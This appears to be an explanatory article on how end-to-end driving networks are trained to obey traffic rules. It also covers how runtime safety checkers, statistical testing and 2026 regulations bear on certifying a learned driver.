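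Tesla's hand-written code has also allowed rolling stops. In early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature of its beta software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). People had chosen that behaviour and set its top speed, so the regulator could object to a specific feature and Tesla could switch it off. Since version 12, a network has handled city driving. If it learns the same behaviour from human examples, there is no feature to switch off, so Tesla would have to change the training data or add code that overrides the network.

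### Choosing the examples

The simplest way to teach a driving policy to stop properly is to train it only on drivers who do. Supporters of end-to-end driving often say that it removes "glue code", the hand-written logic that joins modules and handles special cases. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz reply that the glue code has only moved offline. Someone still has to decide what counts as a proper stop, and engineers now apply that decision when they select the training data.

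NVIDIA selected data this way for an early Alpamayo model. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), people labelled clips of human driving with a decision and the reasons for it, and discarded clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. The paper describes the discarding as a step for the human labellers, but people labelled or verified only about a tenth of the data. An AI model labelled the rest.

Automatically selecting clips of correct behaviour is hard when that behaviour is rare. Suppose that 50,000 of a million stop-sign clips show a full stop and the rest show rolling stops. A program that keeps every full stop and wrongly keeps only 1% of the rolling stops would keep 9,500 of them. About one in six of the selected clips would then teach the policy to roll through stop signs.

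Developers can also generate training examples of driving that follows the rules. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated scenes built around 34 traffic signs, each with a program that detects violations. In some scenes the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination, so a planner designed only to get there will break the rule. The researchers added hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight existing planners, then trained a learned planner called PlanT-2 on the best of the resulting drives.

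The eight planners without constraints obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of scenes. They had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores mostly show how planners perform when they are not taught the rules. With the constraints, the planners succeeded in 64.3% to 80.0% of scenes. PlanT-2's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after training, with no constraint acting on it during the test.

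The trained planner broke the sign's rule in 3.4% of the 5,800 test episodes, within the range for the planners with constraints (1.6% to 5.7%). So in this test a learned rule worked about as well as an enforced one. The planner complied least where the rule involved other people, at about 81% for crosswalks and roundabouts. When Smirnova and colleagues removed the identity of the signs from 580 of the scenes, compliance on those scenes fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the planner had evidently learned to use the signs. But 90.3% is well below the 96.6% compliance on the full set, so the 3.4% violation rate may be optimistic.

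The simulator supplied every sign correctly, and each scene tested one main rule. On a real road, cameras can misread a sign, and a car can encounter a stop sign, a cyclist, and a police officer waving it through all at once.

### Penalties during training

A developer can also leave the examples alone and penalize violations. Training adjusts the network to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. In imitation learning the loss measures the distance between the network's trajectory and the human's. A rule adds another term:

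> loss = distance from the human trajectory + λ × size of the violation

The constant λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for a violation. Suppose the human in the recording rolled through a stop, so that stopping fully adds 2 points to the distance term, while rolling adds a 1-point penalty. The network then learns to roll. Tripling λ raises the penalty to 3 points, which favors stopping, but if λ is very high, the network may learn to stop well short of every junction.

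*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines penalties during training with a correction while the car drives. It builds on DiffusionDrive, a planner that adds random noise to a few typical trajectories and refines them in two steps. The planner is trained with added penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. When the trained planner runs, another program makes variants of its top-ranked trajectory, changing heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. The program adds the planner's second- and third-ranked trajectories, scores all the candidates against the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

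On the NAVSIM benchmark, DriveSafer cut the number of plans that scored zero by 48%, from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Nearly all of the reduction was in plans that left the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. The other zero scores, mainly collisions, fell only from 205 to 186.

### Which part did the work

Sural and Rajkumar didn't test the penalties and the runtime correction separately, but they credit the map and the alternative trajectories first and the penalties second. The formula for the drivable-area penalty supports that order. It uses a map that marks each spot as either on or off the road, so shifting the path slightly usually doesn't change the penalty. Training relies on such changes, so the network can't learn much from the penalty unless the code smooths the edges of the map. The runtime correction benefits from using the same map that NAVSIM uses to score the plan, an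 advantage that a car with an outdated map wouldn't have.

*FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a training penalty, then added a runtime correction. The penalty, for bends too tight for the car at its speed, cut the share of plans with such bends from 7.51% to 0.13%, but the share that left the drivable area only fell from 5.42% to 5.06%. The correction, which pushes the trajectory towards the drivable area at each clean-up step, cut drivable-area violations to 2.54% and added about 20 milliseconds of computation, but it raised the share of plans with overly tight bends to 0.88%.

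DriveSafer's training penalty didn't concern the edge of the road, so the study didn't test whether training alone can teach a car to stay on it. *SV-WAM* (2026) suggests that it can. Its drivable-area penalty, applied only in training, raised compliance on a newer version of NAVSIM from 95.6% to 98.6%. That removed about two-thirds of the violations, roughly the same proportion as DriveSafer removed with its training penalty and runtime correction together.

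So DriveSafer's gain on the drivable area could have come from either part. Neither part reduced collisions much, although one of the three penalties targeted them. Avoiding a collision depends on predicting what other road users will do, whereas the edge of the road is fixed on the map.

### Rewards and critics

Reinforcement learning rewards the network for the results of its own trajectories, so the network can learn to stop fully even if hardly any drivers in the training data did. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that chatbot developers use human feedback for the same reason: a reward can distinguish correct answers from common ones.

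The network learns whatever the reward includes. After imitation training, *Alpamayo-R1* used these rewards:

- A larger AI model grades the network's written reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text.
- A simple program gives 1 if the text and the trajectory describe the same manoeuvre, and 0 if they don't.
- A trajectory score favours paths close to the human's and penalizes collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration.

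In a small version of the model, the rewards together cut the share of planned trajectories that came too close to another road user from 6.9% to 3.7%. With the reasoning reward alone, the grades for the model's explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the agreement between those explanations and the planned trajectories fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

None of these rewards is a traffic rule. A rolling stop would get a good trajectory score because it is close to what the human did, hits nothing and is smoother than a full stop. The agreement reward could penalize a rolling stop only if the written reasoning was "stop at the stop sign" and the program that classifies the motion doesn't accept a slow roll as a stop.

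Leaving a property out of the reward can also undo earlier training, as happened to ReCogDrive's driving direction. When Wang and colleagues trained FeaXDrive further on the benchmark score alone, the share of plans with impossible bends rose from 0.88% to 5.79%. Adding a curvature term to the reward held the share to 2.40%, but the planner scored 90.0 on the benchmark instead of 90.6. In *RefineDrive* (2026), a reward with separate safety layers gave the same average progress as training directly on the score and kept collision results at their level before reinforcement learning.

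When a rule is hard to write down, developers can train a critic, a network that judges driving. Waymo's critic helps produce the rewards and penalties that its driving policy learns from in simulation. It also searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the policy on them, tests the result in simulation and uses the critic again to confirm the fix. By December 2025, Waymo's driverless mileage far exceeded its human-driven mileage, so it has plenty of recordings without human drivers' bad habits.

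Waymo's critic may miss the driver's mistakes because both derive from the same foundation model, as does the simulator. If that model has learned the wrong rule for when traffic must stop for a school bus, the driver may pass the bus and the critic may not flag it. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super both as a teacher for smaller driving networks and as a critic for evaluating them. A developer who used it for both would run the same risk.

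All these methods lower the rate of violations in situations like those in training, but none guarantees a maximum rate. Training changes the network's average behaviour without proving that a particular action can't occur. Testing doesn't prove this either. At the usual 95% confidence, a network that broke no rule in 5,800 independent test scenes could still break a rule in about one of every 1,900 similar scenes, and its rate in unfamiliar scenes would be unknown.

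### Enforcing the rule on the road

A checker with a written rule is easier to audit. An inspector can read the rule, test it at its limits and use the log to find each time the checker intervened, as the regulator could with the 5.6 mph threshold in Tesla's old code.

Developers can also adapt written rules to a new country more easily than learned ones. Smirnova and colleagues looked for equivalents of Russian signs in six countries and found them for between 84% of the signs (in France) and all of them (in Turkey). So for most signs, a developer can keep the rule and change only the picture. Rules without signs vary more. For example, turning right at a red light after a full stop is legal in most of the United States and illegal in most of Europe. A developer can handle this difference in a written rule with one setting per country, whereas a network has to learn from examples which law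 applies.

A written rule still depends on perception for its facts, and this dependence was the weak point in the simulated tests of openpilot described in *Lao Siji* (2026). The car spun out in 32 of 433 scenes when it followed the network's raw plan, but never with openpilot's full layer of rules. Further training improved the steering, but under every variant of training the car hit something in front of it in 12 to 18 scenes. Braking for the vehicle ahead depended on a rule and on the original network's estimate of that vehicle, and the extra training improved neither.

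A planner can also apply a rule too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road when a no-overtaking sign appears. If the car travels at 22 m/s and gains 5 m/s on the truck, it needs about nine seconds and 190 metres to pass and return to its lane. A planner that looks four seconds ahead covers only 88 metres, so it finds no violation until the car is beside the truck, with too little room to finish and perhaps none to drop back. The paper uses reinforcement learning to anticipate such violations, so training improves the car's compliance with a written rule.

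### Passing a stopped van across a solid line

Sometimes the sensible action breaks a rule, as with Tesla's puddle. Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a narrow street with a solid centre line. Passing it at 8 m/s takes five seconds. In that time the car travels 40 metres and an oncoming car at 14 m/s travels 70, so the car needs at least 110 metres of clear road, and it can see 150.

A car with a hard rule against crossing a solid line waits behind a parked van until the van leaves. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes such a planner, which disables overtaking as soon as it detects a no-passing zone. Such a rule can be stricter than the law. The British Highway Code, for example, allows drivers to cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Engineers can add that exception, then one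 for roadworks, and so on. According to the survey, rule-following systems fell out of favour because they were too rigid.

A ranked set of rules, or rulebook, lets the car break a less important rule to keep a more important one. Censi and others proposed the idea in 2019, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) builds it into a driving controller. The table lists three rules from left to right, most important first.

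| Plan | Keep a safe gap to oncoming traffic | Don't stay behind a stopped vehicle for more than 20 seconds | Don't cross a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Kept | Broken after 20 seconds | Kept |
| Pass with 150 metres clear | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Pass with 80 metres clear | Broken | Kept | Broken |

The car compares the plans on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. It immediately rejects passing with 80 metres clear. For the first 20 seconds, it chooses to wait because waiting breaks no rule. After that, it chooses to pass with 150 metres clear.

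The result depends heavily on how the rules are ranked. If the solid-line rule ranks above the 20-second rule, the car waits indefinitely, as under the hard rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance* ranks its no-overtaking rule second and a rule about traffic efficiency last, and with a similar order the car would stay behind the van. If a general rule about making progress ranks above the solid-line rule, the car may cross the line to overtake any slow tractor.

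*ScenicRules* (2026) sorts rules into groups, such as safety, road compliance and comfort, whose order of priority can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, so it can drive briefly against the traffic. The order could also change when a stopped van blocks the lane, but the car's perception has to recognize that situation correctly.

A learned policy would probably pass the van, because people do. *Alpamayo-R1* lists this manoeuvre among its driving decisions as an "out-of-lane nudge", a brief crossing of the lane line to get around a blockage. The policy needs no 20-second limit and can respond to cues that nobody listed, such as a courier walking back to the van with empty hands. But nobody can find out beforehand how much clear road it requires, and it may have learned from impatient drivers to cross solid lines.

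Selecting the data doesn't fully solve this, because the labellers have to decide whether crossing a solid line counts as illegal. If they discard every clip of a crossing, the network has no examples of passing the van. If they keep every clip, it also learns from drivers who had no good reason to cross. To keep only the justified crossings, the labellers have to apply a ranked set of rules to each clip themselves.

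A developer can combine the two approaches. In the puddle example, the policy decides whether to cross the line, and a checker enforces only the requirement for 110 metres of clear road.

### Policies that come to rely on the checker

Developers who combine a trained policy with a checker have to decide whether to run the checker during training. If they do, the policy can come to depend on it. Suppose a simulated car approaches a red light, and the checker stops it whenever the policy doesn't. The car stops and the reward is the same whether the policy proposes to brake or to drive on, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to stop.

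In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect of safety filtering during training on small simulated drones flying a figure of eight. The track went slightly outside the permitted area, so the drones had to leave it to stay inside. A perfect score would have been 250.

| How the drone learned | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
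|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, ten times that penalty | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, a hundred times that penalty | 202 | 202 |

The drones that trained with the filter and the small penalty performed best with the filter on, but were useless without it. Penalizing the policy more heavily each time the filter corrected it removed nearly all of this dependence. However, every policy, including those with the heaviest penalty, sometimes broke the safety limits when the filter was off.

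Training without the filter also has a drawback. Those drones scored 22 points lower once the filter was on because they kept trying to do things it prevented. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes the same behavior in earlier work on control systems. It also proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits, as long as the same filter stays in place.

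Some researchers design policies to rely on the safety filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward has no safety term, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter", and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and afterwards. This is reasonable for a robot whose filter has accurate information about its surroundings. But on the road, the filter will sometimes miss a red light, and the policy is supposed to be a separate defence.

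Suppose a policy trained without a checker ignores one red light in 1,000, and the checker misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the car would run one red light in a million. If a policy trained with the checker active ignores half of all red lights, the car would run one in 2,000. With the checker on, the two policies might look equally good in nearly every test.

Reliance on the checker is a particular problem for a company such as Wayve, which licenses one driving policy to several carmakers. If the policy trains with one checker and a carmaker installs another with different limits, the policy may depend on corrections that the new checker doesn't make, or trigger corrections it never encountered in training. A developer can detect reliance before release by running the policy in simulation with the checker switched off and counting the rule violations. The developer has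 to repeat this test after each round of training, because the policy can become reliant at any point while the checker is running.

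## Whether a learned driver can be certified without a separate checker

A developer also loses evidence by retraining the network, because earlier tests covered only the previous version. This loss is part of an argument that nobody can certify a learned driver by itself, so confidence in the car has to come from a separate checker. Certifying a car here means having enough evidence that it fails less often than a stated rate. Legal approval is separate, and requirements differ between regulators.

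### The argument for a checker

To prove that a program is correct, engineers need a precise statement of what it should do, and Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can write one for recognizing pedestrians in images. A specification for a whole driving policy would be harder to write, since it would have to cover judgements such as whether to yield to Kendall's road worker with the carpet. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of no standard for the safety of a car's decisions, as opposed to its functional safety.

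RSS fills part of that gap because it specifies the distances a car must keep. A developer could try to prove that the network always keeps them, without a checker. The obstacle is scale. A proof has to cover every possible input, and Elluswamy estimates that a single input to Tesla's network contains about 1.5 billion image patches. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the network that steered the company's test car in 2016. Jackson and colleagues designed a checker small enough for existing proof tools instead of extending the tools to such large networks.

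Without a proof, a developer can still drive the car and count failures, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this takes far too long. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be 1,000 times safer, which means one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. They add that changing a single line of the planning code would restart the count, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

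Mobileye instead relies on RSS for planning and tests its sensing subsystems separately. According to the RSS paper, if the subsystems fail independently, this reduces the data needed from a billion hours to about 100,000, which engineers can collect once and replay offline.

Waymo's black-box argument for its validation layer is a shorter version of the same case.

A learned driver can't be proved safe, because it lacks a specification and the network is too large, but it can still be tested. The argument over certifying it without a separate checker therefore depends mainly on how many test miles are needed and whether adding a checker reduces that number.

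### Three divided by the rate

If a car fails with probability p in any hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that it drives n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance has to be 5% or less, as in the estimate of three million kilometres for Wayve. That gives:

> n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

The RSS paper's figures correspond to 1/p hours of driving, where p is the probability of failure per hour, so they are about three times too low for 95% confidence. A car that fails on average once in a million hours has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a failure.

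| Claim | Failure-free hours | Miles at 30 mph | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one fatal accident per million hours (RSS paper's figure for humans) | 3 million | 90 million | 10 months |
| At most one failure per 10 million hours (Mobileye's target for eyes-off driving) | 30 million | 900 million | 9 years |
| At most one fatal accident per billion hours (RSS paper's target) | 3 billion | 90 billion | 865 years |

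The last column uses the pace of Waymo's fleet in October 2025. At that pace, a company could test in less than a year whether its cars match human drivers, but could never test whether they are 1,000 times safer. The argument that road testing takes too long is therefore strong for the RSS paper's target, but weak for a developer who only wants to match human drivers.

Even in the first row, a car that only just meets the claim fails the test 95% of the time, and a car must be about four times better than the claim to have an even chance of passing. If one fatal accident happens during the test, the distance needed rises from 90 million to about 142 million miles. The test roads also have to resemble the roads where the car will be used. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads.

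Tesla's fleet drives about 4.4 million hours a day, so it could in principle collect the 3 billion hours in under two years. But people drive many of those hours themselves, and when FSD drives, the car's owner is supposed to correct it, so the data would measure how safely the software and the owner drive together.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Developers can count events more frequent than accidents, such as disengagements, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably doesn't hold in difficult, rare cases. An end-to-end driver that needs help at complicated junctions every 1,000 miles might still have its fatal accidents elsewhere, such as on a fast road at night, where no safety driver saw a need to intervene.

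Simulation can supply miles much faster than road driving. Waymo says it drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, in addition to millions a week on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that showing a simulator to be realistic is as hard as validating the driver. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one policy. Engineers then replace that policy with one that, once in 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model how those drivers react, because the old policy never caused that reaction.

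This example shows that a simulator's accuracy for one driver doesn't guarantee its accuracy for the next. Simulation can still reveal many failures before a car reaches the road, but a developer can't use it alone to claim a very low failure rate. Waymo writes that there is no substitute for driverless miles, because simulation and human supervision can "unconsciously smooth over" new situations.

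Evidence from an old version of a driver can sometimes count toward a new one. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods for carrying it over, provided that the assessor has reason to think the change is an improvement. They also cite proposals to release a system in stages, so that the early safe driving of a small fleet justifies a larger one. The statistical methods can fail if the assessor is wrong about the improvement. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 software update to be an improvement, but the new version drove past school buses that the old one might have waited for.

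The 3/p rule also assumes that the hours are independent, which can be false. Salako and Muhammad calculate how confident a very sceptical assessor should be if successive decisions might be linked. Confidence first rises as the failure-free record grows, then falls back towards zero, a decline the 3/p rule does not capture. Confidence falls because an extremely long run without a failure increasingly suggests that conditions stayed easy, so it provides less and less evidence about the hard cases.

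### The checker needs miles too

Adding a checker changes what a developer has to measure. If a learned driver fails once in 10,000 hours and a checker misses 1% of those failures, the car fails once in a million hours. Testing that rate directly takes about 3 million failure-free hours.

The developer could instead measure the driver and the checker separately. The driver's failure rate is easy to estimate, since 100,000 hours would produce about ten failures. The checker, however, has to catch about 300 failures in a row (3 divided by 0.01) to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of failures. The driver fails about once every 10,000 hours, so collecting 300 failures takes about 3 million hours, as long as the direct test.

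This is no coincidence. If the driver fails at rate p and the checker misses a share m, the developer needs 3/m failures, which arrive every 1/p hours:

> (3 / m) × (1 / p) = 3 / (p × m)

The car's combined failure rate is p × m, so the formula is the same as for the direct test. The checker makes the car 100 times safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate that level of safety if the evidence comes from naturally occurring failures.

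A developer can test the checker in fewer miles only by using failures from other sources. Engineers can feed the checker thousands of deliberately dangerous trajectories in a simulator, or alter recorded sensor data so that a pedestrian disappears from the driver's object list. They can also test the checker with an early version of the driver. If that version fails once every 100 hours, collecting 300 failures takes 30,000 hours, a hundredth of the original driving.

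These savings assume that the checker handles the substitute failures about as well as the natural ones. If it misses 1% of the injected failures but 10% of the natural ones, the car fails once in 100,000 hours, ten times more often than the developer thinks. Engineers tend to inject failures they have thought of, and they probably designed the checker to catch the same ones. An immature driver may mostly make crude mistakes that are easy to catch.

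The objection about simulators applies here too. Adding a checker changes how the car drives, so a simulator validated for the driver alone may be wrong about how other road users react to the checker's braking. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by using recordings to test whether the checker rejects bad trajectories, since that depends only on the situation up to that moment. This doesn't test whether the fallback then avoids the crash, which depends on what everyone does next.

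A developer can combine evidence from natural and injected failures. If the checker catches 30 natural failures in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of them. Collecting 30 takes 300,000 hours of driving and supports a claim of one failure per 100,000 hours without relying on simulation. To claim one per million hours, the developer must still argue that the injected failures resemble the natural ones, but a large error in that argument would probably have shown up in the 30 natural failures.

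### A better driver can make the checker look worse

If the driver changes but the checker stays the same, some of the evidence about the checker should still be valid. But the checker's miss rate also depends on what kinds of mistakes the driver makes.

Suppose that in a million hours the driver makes 98 bad plans around hazards it has detected and fails to detect two hazards. The checker misses one in 1,000 of the bad plans and half of the undetected hazards. It therefore misses about 1.1 of the 100 failures in a million hours, a miss rate of 1.1%.

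Retraining then removes nine-tenths of the bad plans but leaves the failures caused by undetected hazards. The driver now fails 11.8 times instead of 100, yet about one failure still reaches the road. The checker's miss rate has risen to 8.6%, although the checker is unchanged. A developer who multiplied the 11.8 failures by the old miss rate would expect 0.13 failures to reach the road, about an eighth of the true number.

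The example is consistent with the limits of a checker that shares the driver's perception. It is also a reason to record the checker's results separately for each kind of mistake, so that the developer can recalculate the total after each round of training. The total would still leave out new kinds of mistake.

### When a proof can replace the 300 failures

A developer doesn't need to observe 300 failures to validate a property it has proved. In Jackson and colleagues' design, engineers work out in advance why a valid certificate means that the action is safe. Each certificate the checker approves on the road is then what Jackson and colleagues call "a runtime safety case". Their proof covers the checker's program, so tests have to cover only the assumptions, such as how reliably the lidar returns an echo from a dark object.

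This is the strongest case for a separate checker, but it covers only solid objects already in the lane. A checker that has to recognize pedestrians, or that is partly learned like Waymo's validation layer, is as hard to certify by proof as the driver. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance as an open problem in the field.

Waymo describes a framework that combines several evaluation methods with expert judgement to decide whether a system is ready, rather than relying on its checker alone. A company without a checker could use such a framework too, but it would have to show that its network alone makes few enough mistakes.

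### What one failure does to the evidence

In a paper published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference to work out what an assessor may conclude from low-fidelity logs. They call a log low-fidelity if it records that a checker failed but not whether the failure was a false intervention or a missed hazard. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most sceptical conclusion consistent with them.

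In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the checker makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions. Whether the log can distinguish the two types of error matters only after an error occurs. If one occurs after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores its type needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion.

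The gap arises because a checker with a good overall record can still do badly on one type of error. It might almost never brake needlessly but miss hazards more often than the assessor hoped. If the assessor expected a good checker to practically never miss a hazard, one miss is strong evidence that this checker isn't good. Under the paper's most sceptical assumptions, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence.

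At ten decisions a second, 10 trillion decisions take about 280 million hours. Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative and don't convert them into crash rates, so this isn't an estimate for a real car. Still, reporting only the total number of checker errors can make recovery from one error look a thousand times easier than it is.

The paper doesn't compare simulated failures with natural ones, so it gives no rule for how much less a simulated failure should count. But its calculation also depends on simulation, which is used to label each intervention as necessary or unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad assume these labels are correct. Errors in them would add uncertainty that even their most sceptical assessor doesn't account for.

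### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The main rules for driverless cars deal more with evidence and processes than with software design.

| Place | Architecture | Safety case | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations rules | No specific technology | Required | General performance rules without numerical thresholds, monitoring after launch |
| United Kingdom | None named in the Automated Vehicles Act | Not spelled out in the Act | As safe as careful and competent human drivers, or safer |
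| United States, federal | No specific rule | No general requirement | Investigations and recalls after failures |
| China | Detailed technical requirements, including a safe stopping manoeuvre | Assessed | Conformity tests |

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two identical sets of rules for automated driving systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the first set, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it was not yet in force in late 2026. The rules exclude assisted driving, so Tesla's supervised system was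 approved in Europe under other rules.

The new rules require a manufacturer to make a safety case showing that it has identified and reduced the hazards and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no failure rate and requires no particular technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

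A company could therefore apply for certification with a single network and no checker. It would have to explain how it reduces the risk of bad plans, which is easier with a component that blocks them. A low average failure rate might not be enough, because a repeatable flaw, such as always failing to detect a fallen motorcyclist, could still count as an unreasonable risk.

A company that uses a checker would face questions about the failures it injects in testing. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley explains that authorities can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The rules thus leave the regulator to judge how far simulated failures can replace natural ones.

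*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the European Union's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. EU authorities must approve a vehicle before its maker can sell it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards have to be specific and objective, and Sidley notes that none yet covers automated driving systems. A safety case fits badly into that system because experts can disagree about the same argument. In its January notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asks for comments on the UN draft, including possible conflicts with American standards. The UN text won't be binding in the United States unless the government adopts it, which Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix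 of state rules.

For now, federal regulators mostly press companies about a design after something has gone wrong, as with Tesla's visibility monitor and Waymo's behavior around school buses. In Austin, both companies carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel, although Waymo describes a validation layer and Tesla has disclosed no comparable checker. California, by contrast, requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, so a state agency reviews an application before the driver leaves the car.

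Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the closest of these to a standard for results. Its safety principles must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, and it makes the mileage calculation harder because crash statistics don't include a separate rate for careful and competent drivers.

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes the standard as combining technical requirements, an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard builds on the UN text with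 more detailed requirements.

The Chinese standard also requires the car to be capable of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This amounts to requiring a fallback, but not a separate checker that judges every trajectory. More specific guidance may follow, as the wiki Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a November 2026 draft on testing end-to-end driving systems, open for comment until 10 December. A separate mandatory standard covers supervised driver assistance from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

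Salako and Muhammad summarise four industry standards that help manufacturers build a safety case. ISO 26262 covers faults and calls for evidence about each software component, including its safety requirements and tests, which suits a small checker better than a network without a complete specification. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault and calls for evidence from design, testing and operation. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both for AI, and UL 4600 gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim. ISO 26262 also allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. A developer can then hold the checker to the strictest level and the learned driver to a lower one, so carmakers have a practical reason to add a checker even where no regulator requires it.

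### Approving a network that keeps changing

Regulators have to decide what happens to an approval when the developer retrains the network. Under the UN forum's 2024 guidance, AI updates must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification is resumed (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). Another document on the forum's work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats each retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. If "fresh" meant repeating the road test, a company that updates its model every month would have to drive 90 million failure-free miles a month to keep claiming human-level safety, about ten times the pace of Waymo's fleet in October 2025.

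In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, model development, testing and updates. Under the proposal, regulators would not need to approve each updated model again (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulators hadn't adopted it by late 2026. The approach would suit developers of end-to-end drivers, because retraining changes the whole driver. But an audit of a company's processes can establish only that the company tests each version. The authority would still need results from the new network to know how often it fails.
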